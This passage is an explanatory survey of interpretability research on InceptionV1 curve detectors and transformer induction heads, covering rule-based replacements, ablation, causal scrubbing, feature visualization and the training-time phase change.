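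The artificial neurons' similar responses to drawn curves make it more likely that the rest of InceptionV1 could use them, but don't show that it could. Training fitted the later layers to the natural neurons' outputs, including their exact strengths and any irregularities. A copy could have tuning curves of the right shape and still be too strong, too weak or too clean for the circle detectors that depend on it. The direct test is to replace the original neurons with the hand-built ones and compare how accurately the network classifies photographs with the accuracy of the intact network and of a version with the curve neurons silenced.

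### Replacing attention patterns with rules

Adam Scherlis's replication at Redwood Research, published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, included this more direct kind of experiment on induction heads. In two-layer attention-only models, the researchers replaced a head's learned attention pattern with one produced by a simple rule, left the rest of the model running, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

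The measure is the loss. For each token, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the researchers average it over many tokens. A model that gives the right token a probability of 5% has a loss of 3.00 on that token, and a lower loss is better. To put the result on a scale, they compared the replacement with ablation, which removes the head's contribution altogether:

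recovered = (L_ablated − L_replaced) / (L_ablated − L_original)

The losses in this table are invented, but they give the percentages that Scherlis reported for the induction head.

| Version of the induction head | Loss | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated | 3.20 | 0% |
| Attention from the simple rule | 3.07 | 65% |
| Simple rule plus longer matches | 3.05 | 75% |
| Original | 3.00 | 100% |

In this example, removing the head makes the model 0.20 worse. With the simple rule in place, the model is 0.07 worse than the original, so the rule recovers 0.13 of the 0.20, or 65%.

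Replacing the previous-token head with a rule that puts all the attention on the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, the researchers used a rule that attends to the first token in the text and to exact matches of the form [A][B] … [A], which recovered about 65%. The trained head also matched longer patterns, [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], which help when the current token is common. Adding these to the rule recovered another 10%.

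The additional 10% understates the effect of longer matches. Every two-token match is also a one-token match, so part of that effect was already counted under the simple rule. If the researchers had started with the longer matches, those would probably have scored more than 10%, and the simple rule would have added less than 65%.

Scherlis doesn't explain the remaining quarter. Some of it may come from how the head divides its attention among several matches, or from matches between similar tokens, such as the same word with and without a capital letter, but both are guesses. The figure does show that the textbook rule, even with longer matches added, leaves out something that affects the model's predictions.

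The percentages also depend on the baseline. If ablation had raised the invented loss to 3.35 instead of 3.20, the same simple rule would have recovered 0.28 out of 0.35, or 80% rather than 65%. The 99% and the 65% have different baselines because each is measured against the removal of a different head. If removing the previous-token head raises the loss more, the 1% that its rule fails to recover is a share of a larger increase.

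### Only the attention was idealized

This experiment involved much less rebuilding than the curve network. Redwood replaced only the table of attention shares and kept the head's learned OV circuit, along with the trained embeddings, other heads and final conversion into logits. Scherlis reported that the induction head's OV circuit copies tokens, with some fuzzy matching of tokens that have similar meanings. The 65% figure doesn't show whether plain copying would have been good enough, because the experiment used the learned OV circuit, including its fuzzy matching.

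The replacement also skips the calculation that normally produces the attention pattern. Instead, a rule in the researchers' code finds the earlier [A] and points the head at [B]. A trained head could find [B] by matching labels from a previous-token head, or by copying the position of the earlier [A] and adding one. If the original and ablated losses were the same, the rule would get the same score in either case, so the score can't distinguish the two methods. Redwood's evidence that its heads used labels comes from their weights.

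The experiment replaced only a small part of the model, but it tested the replacement inside the model. The learned parts received the output of the idealized head, so any mismatch showed up in the predictions. The curve comparison used weights that were all set by hand, but it compared only the responses to drawings. Redwood later developed causal scrubbing, a more general way of testing explanations by intervening inside a model.

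### Writing induction weights from scratch

A complete set of hand-chosen weights for induction does exist, in mathematical proofs. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, prove that a transformer with two layers, a single head in each and no MLP layers can perform induction as accurately as one likes. They start by defining the target as a formula:

output = Σ_s share(s) · x_s

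share(s) = softmax of x_Lᵀ W\* x_(s−1)

In this definition, an induction head compares the last token, x_L, with x_(s−1), the token before each candidate x_s, and copies x_s in proportion to how well the two match. The matrix W\* defines what counts as a match. If x_L has appeared several times before, every earlier occurrence gets the same score. Wang and colleagues contrast this with previous definitions that use only the most recent occurrence, so even formalizing induction involves choosing how to treat repeated matches.

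In the construction, the first-layer head attends by distance alone, because its query and key matrices are zero. A token z places back gets a score of −p(z − 1), where p sets how steeply the score falls. In a long text, the token just before gets a share of the attention equal to 1 − e^(−p), which is 63% when p is 1 and 99.3% when p is 5. The second-layer head compares content regardless of distance. The residual stream has twice as many entries as a token needs, so it can hold each token and its predecessor side by side.

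The error is at most C / e^p for text of any length, where C is a constant. A sharp enough previous-token head therefore makes the circuit arbitrarily accurate.

This proves that two heads are enough, while the trained model that Wang and colleagues take as their starting point had twelve heads per layer. It doesn't prove that training would find these weights, which Wang and colleagues treat as a separate problem by analyzing how a simplified transformer changes during training.

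Confusing the two problems can be misleading, as longer matches show. In *Transformers on Markov data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues define a kth-order induction head as one whose attention is highest exactly where the k preceding tokens match the last k tokens of the text. The obvious way to build one in two layers uses k heads in the first layer, with one attending one place back, another two places back, and so on. Earlier researchers had concluded from such constructions and from their own experiments that a two-layer model needs more heads as k grows.

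Rajaraman and colleagues trained small transformers on random sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous k. With one head per layer, a two-layer model learned sequences with k = 4, and a three-layer model learned sequences with k = 8, the largest value they tried. The known constructions did not cover the solutions these models learned.

Rajaraman and colleagues then looked for constructions that need fewer heads. In one, each layer doubles the number of tokens a position has information about, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of k. The first layer combines a token with the one before it, and the second combines that pair with the pair two places back, which makes four tokens. Another construction handles any k with three layers of one head each. It relies on layer normalization, a rescaling step that many simplified analyses leave out. The researchers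 call these results partial explanations of what they observed. A hand construction gives an upper limit on what a task requires, and a trained network may use less or do the task another way.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Setting weights by mathematical argument is slow, and a compiler can automate it. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do, and *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. In plain words, an induction program in this style would have three steps:

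```
previous[j] = the token at position j - 1
match       = every position j where previous[j] equals the present token
output      = the tokens at the matching positions
```

The first line calls for a previous-token head. The second determines where an induction head attends, and the third determines what it copies.

Compiled models are useful mainly for testing the tools that researchers use to study trained models. Researchers already know the circuit in a compiled transformer, so they can tell when a circuit-finding method gets it wrong. They can't check a method this way on InceptionV1 or a trained language model, because they don't know those circuits in advance.

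But compiled transformers are tidier than trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the compiled programs use hard attention, where each position is either selected or not, and that the compiler stores different variables in directions at right angles. In a trained model, attention comes in degrees and features can share directions, so a tool that works on compiled weights may fail on learned ones. Researchers have tried to reduce these differences, for instance by translating compiled transformers into ones whose weights have the same statistical distribution as trained weights. *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

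Another way to address the gap is to constrain training. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes earlier work by Friedman and colleagues, who trained transformers under constraints that guarantee they can be translated into readable programs. Ordinary training can find such programs when the architecture allows nothing else. Researchers would still have to study an unconstrained network to establish whether it contains one.

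### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

A successful rebuild proves that the proposed mechanism can produce the measured behaviour, but not that the original network uses it, since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to read the weights of a compiled transformer and write out the program it was compiled from. The model reproduced the original program exactly in a little over 30% of cases, but more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. So roughly four in ten were different programs that did the same thing, though some of the differences may be trivial, such as two lines in a different order. A test of behaviour alone could not have distinguished these programs from the originals.

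The same problem arises with curves. Fel and colleagues treat the layer's curve response as one block made of waves rather than a set of separate detectors. Someone could build ten neurons by adding up those waves, test them on drawn curves, and perhaps get as good a match as Olah did. The test would then support two conflicting descriptions of the layer's basic units.

Olah's rebuild matches the humps in the original neurons' response curves, and it also follows the stages that the researchers had already read from the learned weights. It therefore adds evidence that those stages are enough to produce a curve detector, which the researchers could not be sure of from looking at the largest weights.

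Recent work on language models shows why we need to test separately whether a circuit can do a task and whether the model uses that circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, then removed everything that a particular task did not seem to need. This often left a small, readable circuit that could do the task. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the main results and presented evidence that these circuits may not match what the full models compute. If so, even a circuit cut directly out of a network can do a task differently from the full network.

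A researcher could also recover 100% of the loss by copying the induction head's learned attention pattern into the "rule", but this would explain nothing. The 65% recovered by the actual rule is informative because that rule fits in one sentence, and each extra clause that raises the score makes the explanation longer. The clean-room condition guards against the same kind of copying in the curve network, where reusing the original weights would have produced a perfect match.

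The unrecovered part measures what an explanation omits, but only in the units of the test. Averaging the loss hides large errors on rare inputs. Suppose an idealized head makes the right token about seven times less likely in one case out of a thousand, adding 2 to the loss each time. The average loss rises by 0.002. If removing the original head would have raised it by 0.20, the idealized head still recovers 99% of that increase.

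## Removing and replacing parts inside the network

A claim that part of a network "causes" something can be about what makes the part respond or about what the part does for the network. Researchers test the first by changing the image or text, and the second by removing or replacing the part while everything else keeps running. A neuron could respond only to curves and still contribute nothing to the network if all its outgoing weights were zero.

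The causal evidence on curve detectors is mostly about what makes them respond, while for induction heads it is mostly about how they affect the model's predictions.

### What makes a curve detector respond

*Curve Detectors* uses feature visualization and attribution to argue that the neurons detect curves themselves, rather than something that accompanies curves. The OpenAI group believed that these methods established a causal link, because running a neuron "in reverse" produces a curve.

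The argument has some force. If a neuron responds to clocks, that doesn't show whether it detects the rim, the numerals or the hands. Feature visualization intervenes on the input. It starts from random noise, which contains no clocks, so if it ends in a bare curve, the curve raised the neuron's output.

Attribution covers the step from layer 3a to layer 3b. The contribution of neuron c at offset (i, j) is its activation multiplied by its weight:

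contribution = w_c(i, j) · a_c(x + i, y + j)

Silencing that neuron at that position, with the rest of its layer held fixed, would subtract exactly this product from the curve detector's total. In the invented example with small arches and small bowls, the bowl detector contributes −7 to a total of 18, so silencing it would raise the total to 25. For the real curve detectors the prediction is approximate, because their connections to 3a run through intermediate neurons that have their own cut-offs.

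The group made pictures from the absolute values of these contributions, so the pictures include whatever inhibited the neuron along with whatever excited it. A curve in such a picture may therefore have lowered the neuron's response.

### How far to trust an optimized image

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) made the most direct challenge to this use of feature visualization in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first built networks in which the method fails completely.

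In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues took a unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 that responds to feathers. They added a new unit that also responds to feathers in photographs, but whose feature visualization shows a donut. The method uses a small classifier that is 99.49% accurate at distinguishing photographs from the synthetic images that arise during feature visualization. For a photograph, the classifier lets the feather signal through and pushes the donut signal below zero, where the cut-off removes it. For a synthetic image, it does the reverse. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

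They also manipulated feature visualizations without a classifier, in a different network called ResNet-50. Feature visualization usually produces much larger activations than any photograph does, so they added units that activate only at those higher levels. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

These constructions show only what is possible, since nobody had tampered with InceptionV1 before the curve research. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested the unmodified network. They chose units in the last layer, because each one stands for a known category. For each unit, they compared the activity that its visualization produced in every earlier layer with the activity that photographs of the category produced. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between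 photographs of different categories. Through about the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0.

Layer 3b is in that part of the network, but the test used visualizations of categories, not of curve neurons. An optimized image for a category passes through the entire network, whereas one for 3b:379 passes through only a few layers. The equivalent test would compare the activity that the neuron's visualization produces in 3a with the activity that photographs of curves produce there. I would be surprised if the two matched perfectly, since the optimized images have combing and a plain curve doesn't.

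Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what researchers can learn from feature visualization alone. Suppose a researcher knows only which images produce a neuron's highest and lowest outputs, and what those outputs are. If the outputs range from 0 to 1,000, the researcher could guess 500 for every other image and never be off by more than 500. For neural networks in general, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any neuron there is another that has the same two extremes but responds very differently to other images.

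This is a worst-case result, and it applies to someone who has only the visualizations. The OpenAI group had also read the curve neurons' weights and recorded their responses to photographs and drawings, which samples the behaviour in between. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore, not to confirm, and always combining it with other methods. They note that Olah and colleagues had also recommended combining methods.

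By that standard, *Curve Detectors* bases its causal claim on the wrong experiments. The tests with drawn curves are better evidence because the researchers controlled what changed.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tested how well optimized images help people predict the effect of changing a photograph. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to say which would activate a unit more. Those first shown optimized images that strongly activate the unit were right 67% of the time, compared with about 60% for those shown no such images and 50% for guessing. Ordinary photographs that strongly activate the unit helped about as much as optimized images.

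### What would happen without the curve neurons?

None of these experiments shows what InceptionV1 would lose without its curve detectors. The causal argument in *Curve Detectors* does not involve removing the neurons. Judging by the outgoing weights, circle detectors in layer 4a take strong input from curve detectors, so they should respond less to circles if the curve detectors were removed. But the weights don't show how much less, or whether the network would classify photographs any worse.

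Zeroing a curve neuron would be a fairly small change, since one such neuron, 3b:379, already outputs zero at about 89% of positions. But the result would be hard to interpret, because other neurons in the layer also respond to curves at similar angles. If accuracy barely fell, curves might matter little for naming objects, or the remaining neurons might have supplied the same information.

A narrower experiment would be easier to interpret. Researchers could silence all ten neurons, show the network drawn circles, and measure how strongly the circle detectors respond. For comparison, they could then silence ten other neurons from the same layer with similar levels of activity.

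### Two ways to remove an attention head

Olsson and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on induction heads to test their effect on in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text and on the 500th. In their trained models with two or more layers, the difference is about 0.4. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, a model typically assigns the right token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. They picked the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, but other choices led to the same conclusions.

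They describe two ways of removing a head:

- **Full ablation:** run the model with the head's output set to zero. Everything later in the network can change, including where later heads attend.
- **Pattern-preserving ablation:** run the intact model and save every attention pattern. Then run it again with the head's output set to zero, and force the other heads to use the saved patterns. The missing head can then affect what later heads move, but not where they attend.

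The choice matters a lot for a circuit made of two heads. In the toy model from the worked example, the text is start, [A], [B], [C], [A], and the right prediction is [B]. Without the previous-token head, there are no labels to match, so the induction head spreads its attention evenly over the five positions and favours [A] because it appears twice.

| Version of the toy model | Probability of [B] |
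|---|---|
| Intact | 98% |
| Induction head removed, by either method | 33% |
| Previous-token head removed, full ablation | 21% |
| Previous-token head removed, patterns preserved | 98% |

With the patterns preserved, the previous-token head seems to do nothing, because its whole effect is already in the saved pattern. The paper's main results use pattern-preserving ablation, so the induction head gets credit for an effect that depends on both heads.

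Olsson and colleagues' choice makes sense because, in an attention-only model with fixed patterns, the logits are a sum of one term per head and one term that depends only on the current token, apart from a rescaling step. The current token alone can't explain why predictions improve later in a text, so the improvement has to come from the heads. Removing them one at a time therefore measures each one's share almost exactly.

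### More than 50,000 removals

The small models had between one and six layers, with 12 heads in each layer. A series of six models has 252 heads. The researchers had saved 200 snapshots of each model during training, so testing every head in every snapshot of one series takes 50,400 removals. They ran each test on 10,000 passages of text.

Induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning in the small attention-only models, and still did at the end of training. This result is the strongest evidence in the paper because it comes from changing the model and measuring the effect.

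Removing most of the other heads made the score go up. It seems absurd that damaging a model would help it learn from context, and these invented losses show how it can happen:

| Version | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.40 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary head removed | 3.60 | 3.10 | 0.50 |
| Induction head removed | 3.42 | 3.30 | 0.12 |

Suppose the ordinary head helps with common phrases. Removing it raises the loss everywhere, but less at token 500, because some of those phrases have already appeared in the text by then and the induction heads can predict them by copying. The gap between the loss at token 50 and the loss at token 500 therefore widens, even though the model is worse on average at both. Olsson and colleagues give essentially this explanation. A change in the score can thus reflect a change at token 50 as much as one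 at token 500.

They also used a second outcome measure that avoids this problem. They recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed during the short period of training in which induction heads form. They then removed each head and checked whether the losses moved in the same direction as they had in training. Removing induction heads moved the losses in the opposite direction, as if it undid that part of training.

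The researchers found exceptions they couldn't explain. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that is not an induction head has an effect similar to removing an induction head. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one of the induction heads changes the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others.

The researchers were confident that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models with MLP layers, but they had only suggestive evidence that these heads are its main source. MLP layers can interact with attention layers so that the total effect is no longer the sum of each head's effect. If two heads do similar work, removing either one may do little damage because the other remains.

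"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" does not include these tests for its largest models, because they would have required too much computing. The number of heads grows roughly as the cube root of the number of parameters, and the computing needed for each test grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Testing every head in a model 1,000 times larger therefore takes about 10,000 times as much computing. As a result, the paper has no removal experiments to support its boldest hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

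### Removing paths

Elhage and colleagues had already used saved attention patterns in 2021, when they tested how much virtual attention heads matter. A virtual attention head is a path through two heads, and nobody can set it to zero directly, because its contribution is mixed into the later head's output. They separated the paths by running the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
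2. Run it with those patterns, saving each head's output but adding zeros to the residual stream instead. The prediction now depends only on the present token.
3. Run it again, this time adding the outputs saved in step 2 and saving the new ones. The added outputs came from heads that could read only the token embeddings, so the prediction now includes every path through one head and none through two.
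4. Repeat, adding the outputs saved in the previous run, to include paths through two heads.

The fall in loss from one run to the next measures how much the newly included paths contribute. Paths through two heads contributed so little that Elhage and colleagues turned to individual heads. They concluded that the second-layer heads, which include the induction heads, deserved the most attention.

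The saved attention patterns also limit this result. The previous-token head contributes by changing where the induction heads attend, and every run after the first reuses saved patterns that already include that change. Elhage and colleagues said explicitly that the test shows nothing about the importance of K-composition.

### Swapping in activations from other texts

Removing a head can show that it matters, but not whether an explanation of how it works is correct. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method for testing the explanation. An explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter for a given part. Researchers can therefore replace the part's activation with one from another input that is the same in every respect relevant to the explanation. If the explanation is right, the model should behave as before.

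Suppose the hypothesis is that an induction head's key depends only on the preceding token. To test this, researchers can replace the key at "Dursley" in a text containing "Mr Dursley" with the key at "Darcy" in a text containing "Mr Darcy". When "Mr" comes up again in the first text, the head should still attend to "Dursley" and predict it, because the preceding token is the same and the copied information still comes from "Dursley". If the prediction gets worse, the key must have contained something else the head was using, perhaps the surname itself or the word before "Mr".

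A write-up of the method, also titled *Causal Scrubbing*, points out that researchers needn't design a new ablation for every hypothesis, since the hypothesis determines which activations to swap. They can start with a broad claim and make it more specific while checking how much of the model's behaviour is preserved.

In *Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads*, Chan and colleagues applied this to a two-layer attention-only model, starting with a simple hypothesis much like the account in Olsson and colleagues' paper. This hypothesis recovered 35% of the model's performance, according to *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a set of reading notes on the work. Chan and colleagues then changed what the head's queries and values could depend on, and allowed the head to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. With these and other changes, the hypothesis recovered 86%.

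The 35% starting point is lower than the 65% that Scherlis reported for a simple attention rule, but the tests differ. Scherlis replaced only the attention pattern, while causal scrubbing also tests claims about what information goes into the queries, keys and values. This result suggests that the textbook account leaves out a good deal even in a two-layer model, about as favourable a case as one could find.

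The 86% also needs some caution, because a hypothesis that treats everything as relevant allows no swaps and would score 100%. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that their final hypotheses were neither fully specific nor fully understandable to a person. According to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, this work contributed to the organization's decision to drop some of its interpretability research.

### Few-shot tasks in larger models

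Most people who talk about in-context learning mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several examples of a task and the model has to handle a new case. Later studies removed induction heads from larger models and measured this ability instead of comparing the 50th and 500th tokens.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing even a small number lowered performance on abstract pattern recognition tasks by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of random guessing. It also made the models substantially worse at ordinary language tasks.

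Other researchers had meanwhile found a different candidate. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital. When researchers extract it from certain attention heads and add it to the model's activations, the model will do the task without useful examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined the heads that contribute most to these vectors in GPT-J, an open language model. On few-shot prompts, the heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads might. Some also passed the test on repeated random tokens, but several did not.

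Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by its attention on repeated random tokens. The function-vector score takes more steps. For the capitals task, one would:

1. Record the head's average output on correct prompts, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:".
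2. Shuffle the answers, so that the prompt reads "France: Tokyo, Japan: Paris, Peru:" and no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Insert the average output from step 1 and measure how much the model's probability for "Lima" rises.

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the two groups overlapped by 5 to 15%. The scores were still related. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and typical induction heads ranked equally high on the function-vector score.

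This overlap could mislead anyone who removes induction heads without checking what else they do, so Yin and Steinhardt ran the experiment in two versions. In the first, they removed between 1 and 20% of a model's heads in order of score. Removing either induction heads or function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads hurt it most. In the second version, they kept any head that ranked in the top 2% on the other score. They measured accuracy with ten-example prompts on 19 tasks not used to calculate the function-vector scores, and they also measured the change in loss between tokens 50 and 500.

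| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Improvement from token 50 to token 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing top function-vector heads | Little worse than removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger effect than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing top induction heads | Much worse, especially in larger models | Smaller effect |

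In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two groups had similar effects on few-shot accuracy.

Yin and Steinhardt also removed heads more carefully than by setting their outputs to zero. They replaced each head's output with its average. Later layers have usually adapted to this average, and zeroing the head removes it along with the information. Li and Janson (2024) make the general point in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*. Suppose zeroing a head raises the loss by 0.5 and replacing its output with the average raises the loss by 0.2. Neither replacement carries any information about the input, so the extra 0.3 can't come from losing that information. Yin and Steinhardt's findings held up when they tried zeros or the outputs of other heads.

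Their comparison still favours function-vector heads in one respect. The function-vector score measures a head's effect on the answers to few-shot prompts, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends on random tokens. We would therefore expect removing heads with high function-vector scores to affect few-shot answers, even on new tasks. The induction score also leaves out copying, which Olsson and colleagues made part of the definition of an induction head. It could therefore include heads that attend to the right token but suppress it, and removing those along with real induction heads might partly cancel the damage.

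These objections do not explain why removing high-scoring induction heads did about as little harm as removing random ones. If literal induction were the main source of few-shot learning in models of this size, removing the high-scoring heads should have done more harm.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues knew of both ways to measure in-context learning and chose the fall in loss because it covers everything a model picks up from a text and does not depend on a choice of tasks. They acknowledged that this measure doesn't isolate any particular ability.

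The two measures test different abilities. In ordinary text, later tokens are easier to predict partly because names and phrases recur, and an induction head is well suited to predicting these repeats. In the capitals prompt, the answer, "Lima", has not appeared before. A head that copied literally could only produce "Paris" or "Tokyo", so the model has to identify what the examples have in common and then supply the answer from what it learned in training.

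The scores from the 2022 paper also suggest that the fall in loss misses important differences between models. Loss falls by about 0.4 between the 50th and 500th tokens in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins. An ability could therefore improve greatly with size and hardly affect the score.

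This removes much of the apparent conflict between the findings of Olsson et al. and those of Yin and Steinhardt. Induction heads can cause much of the improvement in a model's predictions over a long text and still contribute little when a large model answers few-shot questions.

This does not settle the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot performance. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that earlier experiments removed heads that do both jobs and attributed the damage to the loss of induction. Differences between the tasks may also matter, since completing an abstract pattern that repeats within the prompt is closer to what induction heads do than answering a question about capitals. Model size is an unlikely explanation, because both of Crosbie and Shutova's models are larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

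Some heads could reasonably be classed as either induction heads or function-vector heads. Olsson and colleagues meant their hypothesis to include heads such as the translation and pattern-matching heads in their 13-billion-parameter model. Yin and Steinhardt's experiment would not remove such a head if its function-vector score were high enough. But their two groups of heads overlap so little that a broader definition of induction would have to include many heads that do not rank near the top on random tokens.

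The later results give only limited support to Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis about large models, even on the measure they chose. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models below 160 million parameters, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads affected the fall in loss no more than removing random heads did. Above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, but the difference shrank as the models grew. These models have MLP layers, so the findings do not contradict the 2022 result for small attention-only models, where removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all of the fall in loss.

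## Comparing many networks and whole training runs

Removing a head from a finished model shows what the head does in that model, but not how it formed or whether other models have a similar one. Researchers study those questions by comparing networks with each other, or one network with earlier versions of itself.

Olsson and colleagues compared 34 transformers and followed them through training. The 34 included the small models from the removal experiments, six larger models with between 13 million and 13 billion parameters, and a few with a modified design. The researchers had saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training, but only 14 or 15 of each large one. They scored the heads in every snapshot to see when induction heads appeared and what else changed at the time.

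### The phase change

Every model with at least two layers went through an abrupt change early in training. Olsson and colleagues place it between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, which for the large models is 1 to 2% of the way through. Their notes on the small models give about 1 to 3 billion, out of roughly 10 billion in total. They called it a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. Several things happen in this window:

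- Induction heads form.
- The model becomes much better at using earlier parts of a text.
- The loss, which otherwise falls more and more slowly, briefly falls faster, leaving a visible bump in the curve.
- The model's predictions start to change in a different way. Olsson and colleagues tracked the loss on 10,000 fixed tokens and reduced those numbers to a path on a two-dimensional plot, and the path turns sharply.

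The bump is striking because a loss curve averages over a huge number of tokens. Learning to do arithmetic, for example, would change the average too little to see. The one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no bump and never became much better at using context.

To measure the use of context, the researchers used the same difference in loss as in the removal experiments, which they call the in-context learning score:

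score = L(50) − L(500)

Here L(n) is the average loss on the nth token. (The paper's formal definition subtracts in the opposite order, but its text gives positive figures.) Loss is measured in nats, which means it is calculated with natural logarithms. Before the window, the score is below 0.15 nats, so the model typically assigns the right token at most about 1.16 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50. After the window, the score is about 0.4 nats, which raises that ratio to about 1.5.

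The score then stays near 0.4 for the rest of training, at every model size, which Olsson and colleagues found strange. But a model's predictions can improve a lot without changing its score, for example if its losses at the two positions fall from 3.4 and 3.0 to 2.6 and 2.2. Lowering the loss by 0.4 from a better starting point is probably harder, so the later model may need mechanisms that the earlier one lacked.

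A model's predictions on the first paragraph of Harry Potter give a more specific clue about what changes during the phase change. The model gets much better at finishing the word "Dursleys", which has already appeared several times. It gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" on both previous occasions. This error is stronger evidence of copying than the improvement is, since many kinds of learning would improve predictions, but the error is what one would expect from a model that had started copying. This is only one passage, which Olsson and colleagues offered as an illustration.

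### Why the timing doesn't settle the cause

The simplest explanation is that induction heads form and the model uses them to learn from context. More than three quarters of the final score appears during the window. But the same pattern would result if something else caused both the heads and the higher score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model first learning to combine heads in different layers. It could then form induction heads and other useful combinations at the same time, and a large model has many more heads available for those other combinations.

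The number of models also makes the coincidence look stronger than it is, because the researchers trained each model only once and used the same text in the same order for all the models trained on a given dataset. But another set of small models trained only on books gave the same result, so the change doesn't depend on one collection of text.

Timing is a weak test for the large models because the researchers saved snapshots of them only at each doubling of the number of training steps. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, so it contains one snapshot, or two at most. Two changes could happen a billion tokens apart and still appear simultaneous.

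Olsson and colleagues also checked whether a scheduled adjustment to the training procedure could have caused the change. They reduced the weight decay setting at about 5 billion tokens, too late to explain the change in the small models. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, overlapping with the start of the small models' window. A gradual rise seems unlikely to cause an abrupt change by itself, but it could affect when the change occurs.

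*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists the coincidence in timing alongside the head-removal experiments as evidence for the mechanism. The 2022 paper has no removal experiments on its large models, so its argument for those models depends heavily on timing.

### Smeared keys

A better test is to change when induction heads can form and see whether in-context learning moves with them. Olsson and colleagues did this by altering the architecture. The keys in an ordinary first layer contain nothing about the preceding token, so they mixed that information in directly:

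k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

The k's on the right are the ordinary keys, and the k on the left is the key the head uses. Each head has its own learned number α, which σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is 1, the head works normally. When it is 0, each position uses the previous position's key, except the first, which keeps its own.

In the earlier example text, start, [A], [B], [C], [A], setting σ(α) to 0 means the keys come from start, start, [A], [B] and [C]. These match the labels that the previous-token head supplied. The query from the last [A] therefore matches the key at [B], which was made from [A]. Only the keys change, so the head still copies [B] itself, and one layer is enough.

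Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change. Deeper models might go through it earlier, since their induction heads would no longer depend on a previous-token head. If induction heads were only one of several major sources, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

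The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, while an ordinary one-layer model trained in the same way did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model. The paper's text extends this to larger models but presents results only for one and two layers.

This is stronger evidence than the original coincidence, because when the researchers changed the architecture, the formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning both shifted. The experiment doesn't isolate induction completely, because smearing lets any head use the preceding token to determine where to attend, and induction is only one use for that. For example, a head could learn to attend from "said" to words that follow "Mr", because names tend to recur. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism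 for a large improvement in in-context learning. They thought larger models could well have additional mechanisms, or switch to different ones later in training.

### Intervening while the circuit forms

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened in the training process itself, using a small artificial task. The model sees images of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then sees one of the characters again and has to give its label. The labels are random in every sequence, so memorizing them doesn't help. An induction head solves the task by finding where the character appeared earlier and copying the label after it.

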